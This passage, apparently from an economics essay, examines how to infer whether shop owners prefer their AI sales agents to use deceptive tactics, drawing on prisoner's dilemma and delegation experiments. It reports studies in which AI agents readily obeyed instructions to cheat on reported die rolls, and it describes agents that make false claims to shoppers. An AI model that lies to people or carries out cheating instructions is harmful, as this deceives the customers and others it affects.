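Experiments with money payoffs in the order T > R > P > S give fairly similar results. The table shows the matching rates that Baader and colleagues found and also the other patterns, averaged over their eight games. For comparison, it includes the replies of the students in Miettinen and colleagues' study.

| Participants | T, R, P, S in points | Match | Always defect | Always cooperate | Do the opposite |
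|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 Zurich students (Miettinen and colleagues) | 50, 30, 10, 5 | 38% | 47% | 9% | 6% |
| 106 online workers (Baader and colleagues) | 600 or 800, 500, 200 or 400, 20 to 180 | 38% | 45% | 12% | 5% |
| 143 Nottingham students (Baader and colleagues) | The same | 37% | 53% | 7% | 3% |

The Zurich sessions took place in 2003 and the other two experiments in 2019 and 2021, so the proportions seem stable over time. Individuals were less consistent, with only 13% of the online workers and 10% of the Nottingham students matching the first mover in all eight games.

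The stakes were also small. In Zurich, ten points were worth three Swiss francs, so a student gained six francs by defecting on someone who had cooperated. That was about $3.50 at the time, and blender sales could easily bring in more.

*The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clark and Sefton, 2001) reports an earlier experiment in which participants in Britain and the United States played the game more than once. The first mover's choice affected cooperation more than any other factor studied, including repetition, payoffs, gender and country. Clark and Sefton took this as evidence of reciprocity and against unconditional altruism. But cooperation fell as people repeated the game, and they reciprocated less often when doing so cost them more.

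Clark and Sefton did not use the strategy method. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) explain in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner’s Dilemmas* that participants played ten times against changing opponents and learned the result after each game. In one treatment, Clark and Sefton doubled T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, which significantly reduced the rate at which people returned cooperation. Doubling T also meant that the pair earned most in total when one player exploited the other, so some second movers may have defected to maximize the total, even though the first mover got little of it.

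The decline with repetition is harder to dismiss. Second movers know what their partner has done, so growing pessimism about partners can't by itself explain why they return cooperation less often. They may have come to understand the payoffs better, or earlier partners may have made them less willing to cooperate. Baader and colleagues also cite an experiment in which conditional cooperation declined when the same people played three times within three months. An owner's replies on her first day with an agent may therefore overstate how willing she will be to match her rivals' restraint later.

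### Do people do what they said they would do?

Ann might calmly say that she would hold back if Bob's agent did, then feel differently when it actually does. Brandts and Charness (1998), in *Hot vs. Cold*, tested this with students in Barcelona. In the "hot" sessions, the second mover saw the first mover's choice before responding. In the "cold" sessions, second movers stated in advance how they would respond to each possible choice. The payoffs for T, R, P and S were 1,600, 1,200, 800 and 400 pesetas, or about $11 to $3.

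Second movers returned cooperation in 10 of 27 hot cases (37%) and 16 of 34 cold ones (47%). The difference was reversed in a second game, chicken, where a player does best by doing the opposite of the other player. There, just over half of the hot responses to cooperation were cooperative, compared with 42% of the cold ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These samples are too small to show that the two methods agree. For the prisoner's dilemma, the 95% interval runs from about 15 percentage points less cooperation under the strategy method to about 35 points more. Brandts and Charness suggest that two effects may cancel out. People may feel a stronger wish to reward or punish a real move, but find it easier to give up money when the situation might never arise.

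The hot sessions also show why researchers like the strategy method. Only 27 of the 124 first movers cooperated, so 97 second movers never revealed how they would have responded to cooperation. In a market where nearly every owner expects aggression, direct observation would produce even fewer replies to restraint. The strategy method gets a reply to restraint from every owner, although an owner who is sure her rival will be aggressive has little financial reason to think carefully about that reply. The researcher can strengthen that reason by having a computer choose some of the first moves and telling owners that half of the computer's moves will be restrained.

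*Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012) made a similar comparison in a repeated game. Second movers returned cooperation 37% of the time when they stated all their replies in advance and 34% of the time when they saw the first move before choosing. The samples were again small, with 30 pairs in each condition and only 18 that provided direct responses to cooperation.

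The method seems to affect how often people punish. Chen and Schonger quote a later survey by Brandts and Charness, which found that people punish significantly more often when they respond to a real action than to a hypothetical one. An owner who says she would stay honest against a lying rival may reconsider after losing a week's sales to him. The "always restraint" pattern should therefore be trusted less than the other three.

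### Asking for replies can change the norm

People can also behave differently under the strategy method because the question suggests what is appropriate. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, gave 1,088 Germans a prisoner's dilemma in which each player had €10 and could transfer any part of it to a partner, who received double that amount. Participants first said how much they expected their partner to transfer and made their own transfer without knowing the partner's. They then said how much they would transfer in response to each whole-euro amount from €0 to €10.

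If only beliefs and preferences mattered, a person who expected €4 should have transferred the amount she later gave as her reply to €4. People transferred €5.94 on average when they chose without knowing the other person's transfer, but their stated replies implied only €4.72. The gap came largely from conditional cooperators who expected low transfers. Those who expected between €2 and €5 transferred significantly more than their replies implied, while those who expected more than half gave nearly the same amount under both methods.

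In a second experiment, Columbus and Böhm asked people to rate how appropriate each transfer was, with a bonus for choosing the most common rating. The analysis covered the 148 who expected transfers of half or less. They rated giving half as most appropriate when players chose without knowing their partner's transfer, and matching the partner's transfer as most appropriate when players knew it. Thinking about the partner's choice seems to have replaced a norm of fair sharing with a norm of reciprocity.

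In the first experiment, everyone made the blind choice before stating the replies, so the €1.22 gap may partly reflect some people becoming less generous as they went on, whichever method they were using. The ratings are separate evidence that the norm changed, but they don't show how much of the gap that change explains.

The problem may be small for two shops with two kinds of agent, because a fully restrained rival resembles a partner who transfers everything, and the two methods nearly agreed for such partners. The danger is greater in the schedule for ten shops, where an owner must say in the middle rows what she would do if three or four of nine rivals held back. She might answer "aggression" because the question prompts her to match the majority, yet choose restraint if she had to set up her agent without thinking about each possible number. A researcher who combined her answers with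 her beliefs would then predict too much aggression.

Ann may also return Bob's restraint out of gratitude, because he did her a favour by choosing it. Shi (2025), in *Essays on Conditional Cooperation*, varied the payoffs in sequential prisoner's dilemmas to separate two aspects of the first mover's generosity, one concerning the first mover's own payoff and the other the second mover's. Both affected whether second movers cooperated. If a marketplace forced Bob to restrain his agent, Ann would have nothing to thank him for and might be more willing to exploit him.

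The researcher can test for this by letting a computer choose Bob's agent in half of the pairs and telling Ann when it did. If she returns restraint only when Bob chose it himself, her R exceeds her T only for voluntary restraint. She would then have an assurance preference when Bob chooses and a dilemma preference when the computer does.

### When an unused plan matters

Chen and Schonger object to the strategy method on theoretical grounds. Stating a reply in advance leads to the same money payoffs as responding to a real move, but people may also care about what they have committed to do in situations that never arise. If they do, the two methods are different games.

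Their example is a small ultimatum game. The proposer can split $4 evenly or keep $3 and offer $1, and the responder accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder feels that accepting $1 damages her honour, a loss worth 50 cents to her. If she faces the offer directly, she accepts it, because $1 minus 50 cents is better than nothing.

Now suppose that just committing to accept $1 costs her the 50 cents. Under the strategy method, if she expects an even split, she gets $2 by planning to reject the low offer and only $1.50 by planning to accept it. So she plans to reject it, and a proposer who anticipates this offers an even split. When she faces offers directly, she doesn't have to commit in advance, so the proposer can safely offer $1.

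The same thing could happen to the shop owners. Suppose an owner has the dilemma numbers, so she gains 2 by exploiting a restrained rival, but she also feels 1 worse off for having planned to exploit an honest rival, even if her rival turns out to be aggressive and she never carries out the plan. If she thinks her rival will hold back with probability p, planning to answer restraint with aggression changes her expected payoff by 2p − 1, so she will plan it only if p is above one half. If she thinks p is only 20%, she will state that she would return restraint, although she would exploit him if he really did hold back. Her stated reply now depends on her beliefs, and she looks as if she has an assurance preference.

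Chen and Schonger's evidence suggests that the choice of method can greatly affect how people behave. In the ultimatum experiments they reviewed, people accepted offers about 20 percentage points more often when responding directly than under the strategy method. In one of their own experiments the difference was 18 points, and it rose to 27 when they drew attention to choices that might not arise. In a trust game, where one player sends money and the other decides how much to return, people returned three times as much when responding directly.

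The trust result implies that stated replies *understate* people's willingness to return a favour, the opposite of the shop example. Chen and Schonger argue that the two methods tend to give different results in simple games with moral content, including prisoner's dilemmas. But neither Brandts and Charness nor Reuben and Suetens found a significant difference there. A researcher can check for one by collecting direct responses from some of the owners. The study would need about 100 replies to restraint under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points.

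### Matching by mistake

Some people may match their partner because they misunderstand the game. Baader and colleagues cite considerable evidence of confusion in public goods games and say that errors may affect conditional cooperation to some extent. According to Columbus and Böhm, Burton-Chellew and colleagues argued in 2016 that the strategy method itself can mislead people into thinking they earn the most money by matching others. An owner who believed this would show the assurance pattern for purely selfish reasons.

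Random answers can't explain much of the matching in Zurich. If confused students had picked their replies at random, they would have produced all four patterns equally often. Only six students did the opposite of the first mover, so we would expect about six random answers among the 36 who matched, and fewer if some of those six chose deliberately. This calculation doesn't detect people who wrongly believe that matching earns more, because they all make the same mistake.

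That mistake should be less common in a sequential prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game. A Zurich student whose partner had cooperated chose between 30 points and 50, and the partner had no later round in which to respond. Miettinen and colleagues also waited to start the experiment until every student had answered the control questions correctly, and Baader and colleagues asked eight questions about the payoffs before every game.

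Baader and colleagues' second experiment provides a better check. In 16 of its 64 games, T was 400 and R was 500, so a second mover would earn more by cooperating. The 12 students who always took the larger sum therefore had to switch between cooperating and defecting, which they could hardly have done without understanding the payoffs. Most of the others responded to the payoffs systematically but less consistently, and errors alone didn't account for their choices.

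Columbus and Böhm have another answer to Burton-Chellew and colleagues, which is that the strategy method may make people match more closely by drawing attention to reciprocity, without misleading them about money. The difference matters for a shop because an owner who matches because she thinks it pays will stop once she sees the earnings table, but one who thinks matching is right may continue.

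A study of owners can separate them fairly cheaply. Before stating her replies, each owner says which agent would earn her more against a restrained rival, and receives a small reward if she is right. The researcher then reports the results with and without the owners who answered wrong. Some owners can also play against a program that represents nobody and earns no money for anyone. An owner who still answers restraint with restraint isn't doing it for a rival's sake, though she may be following a habit that usually serves her well.

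### Restraint for the sake of future gains

Shops usually compete for months, and an owner may hold back this week only because her rival would retaliate next week. Suppose she has the dilemma payoffs and her one rival will stay restrained until she is aggressive, then be aggressive forever. If she is aggressive, she earns 2 more this week than if she had stayed restrained, but 4 less in every later week. If the market has a probability δ of continuing for another week, restraint is better when δ is above (T − R)/(T − P), which is one third here. In a market that is likely to last, she would therefore match her rival's restraint even though T exceeds R in any single week.

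Reuben and Suetens found a way to distinguish this kind of restraint from restraint that people prefer for its own sake. At Tilburg University, pairs of participants played a sequential prisoner's dilemma that had a 60% chance of continuing after each round. A player earned 33 for defecting against a cooperator, 22 for mutual cooperation, 15 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, the chance of continuing would have to exceed 61% to sustain cooperation between players known to be rational and selfish, so the researchers set it just below that.

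Each second mover stated four replies per round instead of two. She said how she would respond to cooperation and to defection if the game continued, and how she would respond to each if this was the last round. The players chose before learning whether the game had ended. Someone who returns cooperation in the last round can't be doing it for future gain, while someone who returns it only when the game continues probably is.

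| Strategy | Reply to cooperation if the game continues | Reply to cooperation in the last round | Reply to defection | Share of second movers' strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defect | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 6% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Under 5% |
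| Other combinations | Varied | Varied | Varied | 13% |

Reuben and Suetens calculated that if second movers had been unable to distinguish the last round from the others, about 31% of the replies would have shown the assurance pattern. Reputation building accounted for 64% of these, and strong reciprocity for only 12%. An ordinary strategy-method study of shops that meet every week could therefore misclassify many patient owners with dilemma preferences as having assurance preferences.

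Given how first movers reacted, reputation building earned almost as much as always defecting, an expected 48.0 points compared with 48.1. People also tended to keep their motives. In the next round, 89% of those whose strategy included no cooperation in the last round chose the same kind of strategy again, as did 75% of those who were willing to cooperate in the last round.

The share of strong reciprocators is surprisingly low compared with the 38% of Zurich students who matched in a single game. Asking about the last round separately might have encouraged people to defect in it. However, when Reuben and Suetens told players that a round was the last and let them see the first move, second movers returned cooperation in only 13% of cases, compared with 21% under the full strategy method. Only eight pairs provided those direct responses, so the comparison is inconclusive. People may also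 treat the end of a relationship differently from a single meeting with a stranger.

In the blender market, the researcher can run a simulated contest that ends at random and ask each owner for separate replies for the final week and for all earlier weeks. An owner who answers restraint with restraint even in the final week ranks R above T when there are no later weeks to consider. An owner who does so only in earlier weeks prefers restraint while her rival can still respond, and her preference may change if the marketplace is about to close or if her rival can't detect false claims.

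The order of moves can also affect cooperation when shops meet repeatedly. Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, point out that moving in sequence doesn't change the conditions under which cooperation can be an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. But in their experiment, it raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate. Two owners who both say they would return restraint may still end up with aggressive agents if they must choose at the same time, because neither has seen the other hold back.

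## Instructions to AI agents as conditional choices

An owner who sends an agent into the market has to tell it in advance how to act in conversations she will not see. If her instructions cover what rivals' agents might do, they are a set of conditional choices like those the strategy method collects in the laboratory. Chen and Schonger argued against that method that planning a reply differs from replying on the spot, because people may care about what they have planned. This objection is weaker for standing instructions to an agent, because the owner makes her actual decision when she plans the replies.

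Some evidence suggests that people treat programming an agent and stating conditional choices alike. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them than when they dealt with others directly. The results were the same when the researchers never mentioned programming and asked people to state a choice for each possible situation before the game. The fairer behavior therefore seems to have come more from planning ahead than from using a machine.

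### A form with three rows

Suppose the ten blender shops set up their agents with a form that lists three situations. For each one, the owner ticks "restrained" or "aggressive", and an aggressive agent may again make false claims about stock, demand and deadlines. With the straight-line values, owners would fill it in like this:

| Rivals' agents that are restrained | Value of restraint | Value of aggression (dilemma / assurance) | Owner with a dilemma preference ticks | Owner with an assurance preference ticks |
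|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 / 4 | Aggressive | Aggressive |
| About half | 4.5 | 7 / 5 | Aggressive | Aggressive |
| All nine | 8 | 10 / 6 | Aggressive | Restrained |

Only the last row separates the two preferences. An owner who ticks "aggressive" there wants the advantage even when no rival threatens her. The middle row shows whether an owner who matches her rivals will hold back only if nearly all of them do. As with the strategy method, the researcher needs a separate paid choice to compare R with P.

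In a simulated market, any of the three rows can determine the owner's pay. The researcher draws one at random, sets the other nine agents to match it, and pays the owner what her agent earns under her answer for that row. The researcher should keep the nine agents' behavior fixed until the end, so that no owner ticks "restrained" just to avoid retaliation.

### People who programmed their own agents

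No published delegation experiment has used quite this form, but some come close. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, an early version of the study just cited, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) put people in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, each member could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120 units, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they all had a 90% chance of losing it.

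In one condition, 90 people each chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them. Three of the agents each paid a fixed amount every round. A "reciprocal" agent paid only if the others had together paid at least 10 in the previous round, and a "compensator" paid only if they had paid 10 or less. In another condition, 48 people each built an agent by setting its first payment, a threshold for the others' total, and its payments when that total was above, equal to or below the threshold.

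About 87% of the agent groups reached the target in both conditions, compared with 67% of groups in which people played for themselves. But there were only 23 agent groups and 12 human groups, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

The settings are more useful here than the success rates. Of the agents that people built, 41% compensated, 31% always paid 2, about 10% reciprocated and 8% never paid. The small share that reciprocated doesn't show that few people have an assurance preference, because the target gives people a good reason to compensate. A group that is falling behind needs more money, and a group that is ahead doesn't. A schedule of replies shows what someone wants in the game she is playing, so the researcher can't apply these proportions to the blender market, which has no such target.

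Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, used a form much closer to the one for the shops. They recruited 460 people online for groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% chance of losing everything if the group missed it. Participants who delegated filled in a table with a starting payment and a reply to each average payment the others might make. They could also enter a second set of replies for the agent to switch to once the common account reached an amount they chose.

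Only 16 of the 284 people who delegated built an agent that paid the same amount whatever the others did. This may overstate the popularity of conditional instructions, because someone who filled in the table at random would almost never enter the same number in every cell. The shops' form has a similar bias, since only two of its eight possible patterns of ticks don't depend on what rivals do. Repeating some rows would catch careless answers here too.

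The agents often failed to achieve what their principals seem to have wanted. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups of agents reached the target (59%), compared with 37 of the 44 groups of people (84%). With three possible payments per round, the groups of agents paid in an average of 92, well above the target. Terrucha and colleagues blame imprecise settings that nobody could correct during the game. People whose groups had failed raised their payments in a second game, which suggests they had been trying to reach the target. For the shops, this is a reason to read the owner's form instead of inferring her wishes from the market's outcome.

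Before the second game, participants could see how the other members of their group had programmed their agents. An owner would need this kind of information to match her rivals, but what each person saw depended on who happened to be in the group. An experiment on assurance would have to assign what owners see, for example by showing some of them nine restrained agents and others nine aggressive ones.

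### Delegation in dilemmas and bargaining

Terrucha and Nils Köbis have designed a more recent study, with 3,200 participants, that includes the games corresponding directly to the two preferences, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Participants play for themselves, must delegate to an agent, or choose whether to delegate, and those who delegate control what their agent does. According to first results from RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where both researchers work, delegation reduced cooperation in both games but increased generosity in the dictator game, where one person divides money and has nothing to fear from the other.

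That contrast suggests that people who delegate expect less cooperation from the other side, since they don't seem to have become more selfish in general. Lower expectations would also explain the stag hunt result, because a player in that game who is sure her partner will cooperate earns the most by cooperating too. But people may also see competition differently when an agent handles it. Their responses to a partner who is certain to cooperate would help separate the two explanations.

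Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, collected choices that were conditional on who made the other player's decision. Participants made one choice in case the other player decided for himself and another in case ChatGPT decided for him. They cooperated with the person 56% of the time and with ChatGPT 49% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, and 76% and 70% of the time in the stag hunt. They also rated the AI as less trustworthy and said they cared less about equality when it made the decision, so both fear and a weaker concern for fairness may have contributed to the lower cooperation. With a small change, researchers could use the same design to collect one choice in case ChatGPT cooperates and another in case it defects.

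In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied how much control people want to keep. The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each: an Advisor that suggested moves, a Coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and a Delegate that acted alone. Players could use or ignore the help on every turn. Afterwards, 44% said they preferred the Advisor and 19% the Delegate, although only the Delegate significantly raised the group's total gains.

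All three players in a group had access to the same kind of help, and none of them decided how aggressively it bargained, so the results don't show what anyone would do against restrained rivals. They do suggest a practical difficulty, because many owners may not want an agent they can't overrule. A researcher who lets owners step in should record when they do, since an owner might tick "restrained" for nine restrained rivals and then contradict that choice by overruling her agent when she meets them.

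The experiment with 1,152 people described earlier, reported in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, varied the other side's conduct by having participants face selfish, cooperative or fair agents. But the participants played for themselves and did not instruct an agent. None of the experiments in which people instructed an agent controlled how much restraint the rivals showed.

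### When the instruction misses what the owner wants

Owners may be bad at putting their wishes into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write a prompt describing how an AI should choose for them. They gave one agent the prompt and another the 13 choices, then compared each agent's choices with the person's own in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices matched the person 74% of the time and the agent with the prompt 71%, and two choices were as informative as the whole prompt.

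The gap is small, and both agents missed more than a quarter of the choices. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, because people don't always choose the same way twice. But the writing was clearly part of the problem, since prompts written by an AI did about as well as the choices. People also did no better than chance when they had to pick which agent would serve them better.

If all of a shop owner's rivals have been aggressive, her past choices don't show what she would do if they were restrained. An agent trained on those choices would keep using false urgency after the rivals stopped. The form avoids this by asking her to choose for that situation too. It also asks for ticks instead of prose, which probably helps, although that result comes from lotteries, which have no rivals, and may not carry over to markets.

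A vague prompt also lets the model's own tendencies influence the choice. "Be competitive but fair" doesn't specify what to do when nine rivals hold back, and neither did the single bargaining style that each participant in Project Deal gave Claude. Models fill such gaps very differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

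These leanings change when the developer releases a new model. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. A software update could therefore make an owner appear to switch from an assurance preference to a dilemma preference. Cooperation in these games also doesn't predict how hard a model bargains, so the researcher can't correct for the leaning with a single score.

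A researcher can measure a model's own leanings by running each owner's prompt on several models, and each model without the prompt. Suppose an agent uses false urgency against restrained rivals in 60% of its conversations with the prompt and 58% without it. The researcher can then infer almost nothing about the owner from the agent's conduct. Explicit instructions should leave less room for such leanings, which is another reason to prefer the form.

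### How the controls change what people ask for

The design of an agent's controls can also change how honest people want the agent to be. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report the results of ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others told a machine how to report them.

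| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people decide whether to delegate and gave almost the same figures for those who did. Köbis and Rahwan's team think people cheat more when they can profit without telling the machine to lie. The figure for the dial may overstate dishonesty, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest and a person who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of choosing it. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers directly.

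The same owner could therefore show different preferences on different controls. If she dislikes ticking a box marked "false claims" more than turning a dial towards "more sales", she may show an assurance preference with the box and a dilemma preference with the dial. Neither answer is wrong, but a researcher who wants to predict what she will do in the market should give her the controls that her real agent has. If those include a dial, he should expect more owners to show a dilemma preference.

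Results for written instructions were closer to those for explicit rules. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents, and by their own account about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating. The experiment found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than humans. But the machines overwhelmingly obeyed requests to cheat as much as possible, while about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by obeying. Köbis and colleagues' results imply that a shop that replaces its salespeople with AI agents may start lying more even if the owner's instructions stay the same.

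The form should also state that each rival agent earns money for another shop's owner. Otherwise some owners may tick "aggressive" in the last row because they picture nine machines whose earnings go to nobody. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants cared little about a machine's payoff when the instructions didn't mention who would get the money, and substantially more when they knew that a person would.

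### What the agent has to observe

An agent can follow a conditional instruction only if it can find out what its rivals are doing. In a simulated market, the researcher can tell the agent how he has set the other nine agents. But the owner has to believe this information is right, or she may tick "aggressive" in the last row out of fear.

Checking a rival's conduct is harder for real shops than for players in the collective-risk games. Every payment in those games was public, but a rival's agent makes its false claims in private chats with shoppers. A shop's agent could pose as a shopper and collect some of these claims, but it would have to know the rival's stock to tell whether "only two left" is false. Even then, it would learn only about past conduct, which may not predict what the rival does next. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games through the ninth of ten rounds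 but never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer respond.

Agents could also read one another's instructions. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read a program's code and predict whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time across 239 programs. Programs that made some choices at random were harder to predict, and an agent built on a language model may be harder still, because the same prompt can produce different behavior.

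Small errors in judging rivals add up when there are nine of them. Suppose all nine are restrained and the agent judges each correctly 88% of the time, with independent errors. It will recognize all nine as restrained only 32% of the time. If its owner told it to hold back only when all nine do, it would be aggressive in about two markets out of three. If she told it to hold back when at least six do, it would make the right choice 98% of the time. So although the last row of the form best identifies her preference, it is a poor basis for running her agent.

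A marketplace that can see every conversation could solve much of this by publishing how many agents made false claims the day before. Domingos and colleagues similarly suggest telling people which agents the others have chosen, much as a pledge would. Either would give the owner's agent a number to compare with her instructions.

The agents would still need an instruction for the first day, when there is nothing to observe. Suppose all ten owners have assurance preferences and tell their agents to hold back if at least six rivals did so the day before. If seven agents start out restrained, each of them sees six restrained rivals and continues, the other three join them, and all ten are restrained from the second day. If only six start out restrained, each of them sees five restrained rivals and turns aggressive, while the other four see six and switch to restraint. That leaves only four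 restrained agents on the second day, so all ten are aggressive by the third.

With the three-row form, eight agents would have to start out restrained. Even seven would be too few, because each of them would see only six restrained rivals out of nine and have to use the nearest row, "about half", where its owner ticked "aggressive". An owner's choice for the first day therefore depends on how many others she expects to hold back, so the researcher should record it separately and not use it to classify her preference.

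## Inferring the preference from behaviour

Surveys, prices and delegation forms all require owners who agree to take part. Often a researcher has only records of which agents owners bought and how they set them, and must infer their preferences from those choices. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. The inference depends on what else the owner could have chosen and on what she believed her rivals would do.

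### What a choice shows at each belief

Let q now be the probability an owner gives to all nine rivals being restrained, and suppose that otherwise all nine are aggressive. (With the straight-line values, q can equally be the share of rivals she expects to be restrained.) She picks an aggressive agent when

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S) > 0.

With the blender numbers, the left side is 3 − q for the dilemma preference and 3 − 5q for the assurance preference.

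| Belief that rivals are restrained | Advantage of aggression (dilemma) | Advantage of aggression (assurance) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 | +2.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +2.1 | −1.5 |

At a belief of 0.1, both owners choose aggression. At 0.9, only the owner with the dilemma preference still does, because the owner with the assurance preference has passed her belief threshold of 0.6.

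The first row shows the problem with sales figures, which is that owners with either preference can make the same purchase. If R, P and S have their usual values, an owner with a belief of 0.1 buys the aggressive agent as long as T is above −19. T is 10 for the dilemma preference and 6 for the assurance preference, so both owners buy it, and observing more purchases in the same market wouldn't help tell them apart. Watching how sales respond to the agent's price is little better. If a unit of payoff is worth $100, the owner with the dilemma preference would pay up to $290 for aggression and the owner with the assurance preference up to $250. But an owner with an assurance preference whose loss from lone restraint was $344 instead of $300 would also pay up to $290.

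Restraint is more informative. Under a dilemma preference, T − R and P − S are both positive, so the owner won't hold back whatever she believes about her rivals. If she does hold back, and could easily have chosen otherwise, then either T − R or P − S is negative. She may have an assurance preference and trust her rivals, or she may be someone who would never lie to a shopper. The researcher can tell which by watching what she does when her rivals turn aggressive.

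### Finding out what owners believe

Suppose Ann and Bob both use aggressive agents. Ann expects one of her nine rivals to be restrained, and Bob expects eight. Ann's choice is uninformative, but if Bob's P − S is 3, his choice shows that his T − R is above −0.375, so he either wants the advantage or nearly does. A researcher who knew only their settings would treat them as the same case.

Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, argues that economists should measure such beliefs instead of assuming them. A single choice places only mild restrictions on a person's preferences and expectations. He finds it odd that economists hesitate to make assumptions about what people want but readily assume that people forecast as well as the available information allows. Labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so he doubts that teenagers all know the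 answer. Shop owners are in a similar position, since their rivals' agents make false claims in private chats.

The researcher should ask the owner to forecast other owners' choices before she configures her own agent, and pay her for accuracy. An owner who has already chosen to let her agent use false urgency has a reason to say that everybody does it.

Beliefs matter less when owners can see what their rivals are doing. Schelling discusses this in a footnote about a person who may prefer to carry a weapon only if everybody else does. If weapons are concealed, he doesn't know whether they do. A marketplace that published each shop's rate of false claims would remove much of the doubt, and an owner who stayed aggressive after reading that all nine rivals had stopped would reveal much about her preference. But Schelling adds that visibility can also change the payoffs, because the risks of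 being armed depend on whether others can see the weapon. If shoppers can read the figures too, false urgency will probably earn less, and the owner's choice will show what she prefers under the new payoffs, not the old ones.

### Why similar shops behave alike

With settings from many cities, a researcher might find that nine of ten florists use false urgency in one city and only one of ten in another. This looks like an assurance preference, since owners are aggressive among aggressive rivals and restrained among restrained ones. Manski distinguishes three explanations for such a pattern:

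- **Endogenous interactions.** Owners respond to what their rivals' agents do.
- **Contextual interactions.** Owners respond to what their rivals are like. A small florist surrounded by large chains may feel she needs every tactic available, whatever the chains' agents do.
- **Correlated effects.** Owners don't respond to one another at all. Most florists in the first city may have bought their agents from the same vendor and kept its settings.

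Data on conduct alone can't readily separate assurance preferences from dilemma preferences, because the average conduct in a city is made up of the individual choices it is supposed to explain. Manski calls this the reflection problem. It is like watching a person and their mirror image move almost together and trying to tell from the movements which one causes the other.

If the researcher plots each florist's choice (1 for aggressive, 0 for restrained) against the average choice in her city, the best-fitting line has a slope of exactly 1. This could be mistaken for perfect imitation, but the slope would also be 1 if he grouped the florists by month of birth, because the choices in each group always average to the value they are plotted against. The method therefore can't test whether florists copy one another.

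A researcher can learn more if he knows who a shop's rivals are and also observes something that affects the shop's own choice, such as its profit margin. He then has to assume that rivals' margins affect the shop only through what the rivals' agents do. Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991) shows when this helps in a linear model. Margins must vary among shops within each city, or the researcher can't separate the effect of a shop's own margin from the effect of its rivals' conduct. Average margins must also differ between cities, or average conduct will be the same everywhere and he will have nothing to compare.

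Even if owners do respond to their rivals' conduct, they may not have assurance preferences. An owner who would like the advantage may not know whether false urgency works. Her best evidence is what similar shops do, because they sell the same blender to the same kind of shopper. She therefore uses the tactic only when they do, as an owner with an assurance preference would.

When rivals stop using the tactic, an owner who copied it to learn from others and has since seen it work should keep using it, while an owner who used it in self-defence should drop it. This test works only if the rivals stopped for a reason other than poor results, because poor results would lead the first owner to stop too.

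The researcher can also publish what each kind of agent earns. Manski notes that new information may change or end imitation based on learning, but should not affect imitation that comes from preferences. In his example of crack cocaine, young people in the 1980s may have seen their peers apparently enjoying the drug, while those in the 1990s had seen what became of the addicts. If so, a warning campaign might have worked early in the epidemic and been unnecessary later.

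### Changes that come from outside

Laboratory researchers can set the rivals' conduct. In a real market, a researcher has to wait for something else to change it, and whatever does so must affect the owner's choice only through the rivals' conduct. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction, and it is usually the weakest part of the argument.

A rule that binds only some shops can show which preference the exempt shops have. Suppose a marketplace bans false urgency for its larger sellers, which include seven of the ten blender shops. Each of the other three now has seven restrained rivals out of nine. Under the dilemma preference, aggression is worth 8.7 to an exempt shop and restraint 6.4, so it stays aggressive. Under the assurance preference, aggression is worth 5.6 and restraint 6.4, so it switches to restraint. The behaviour of the seven larger shops doesn't show their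 preference, because they have no choice.

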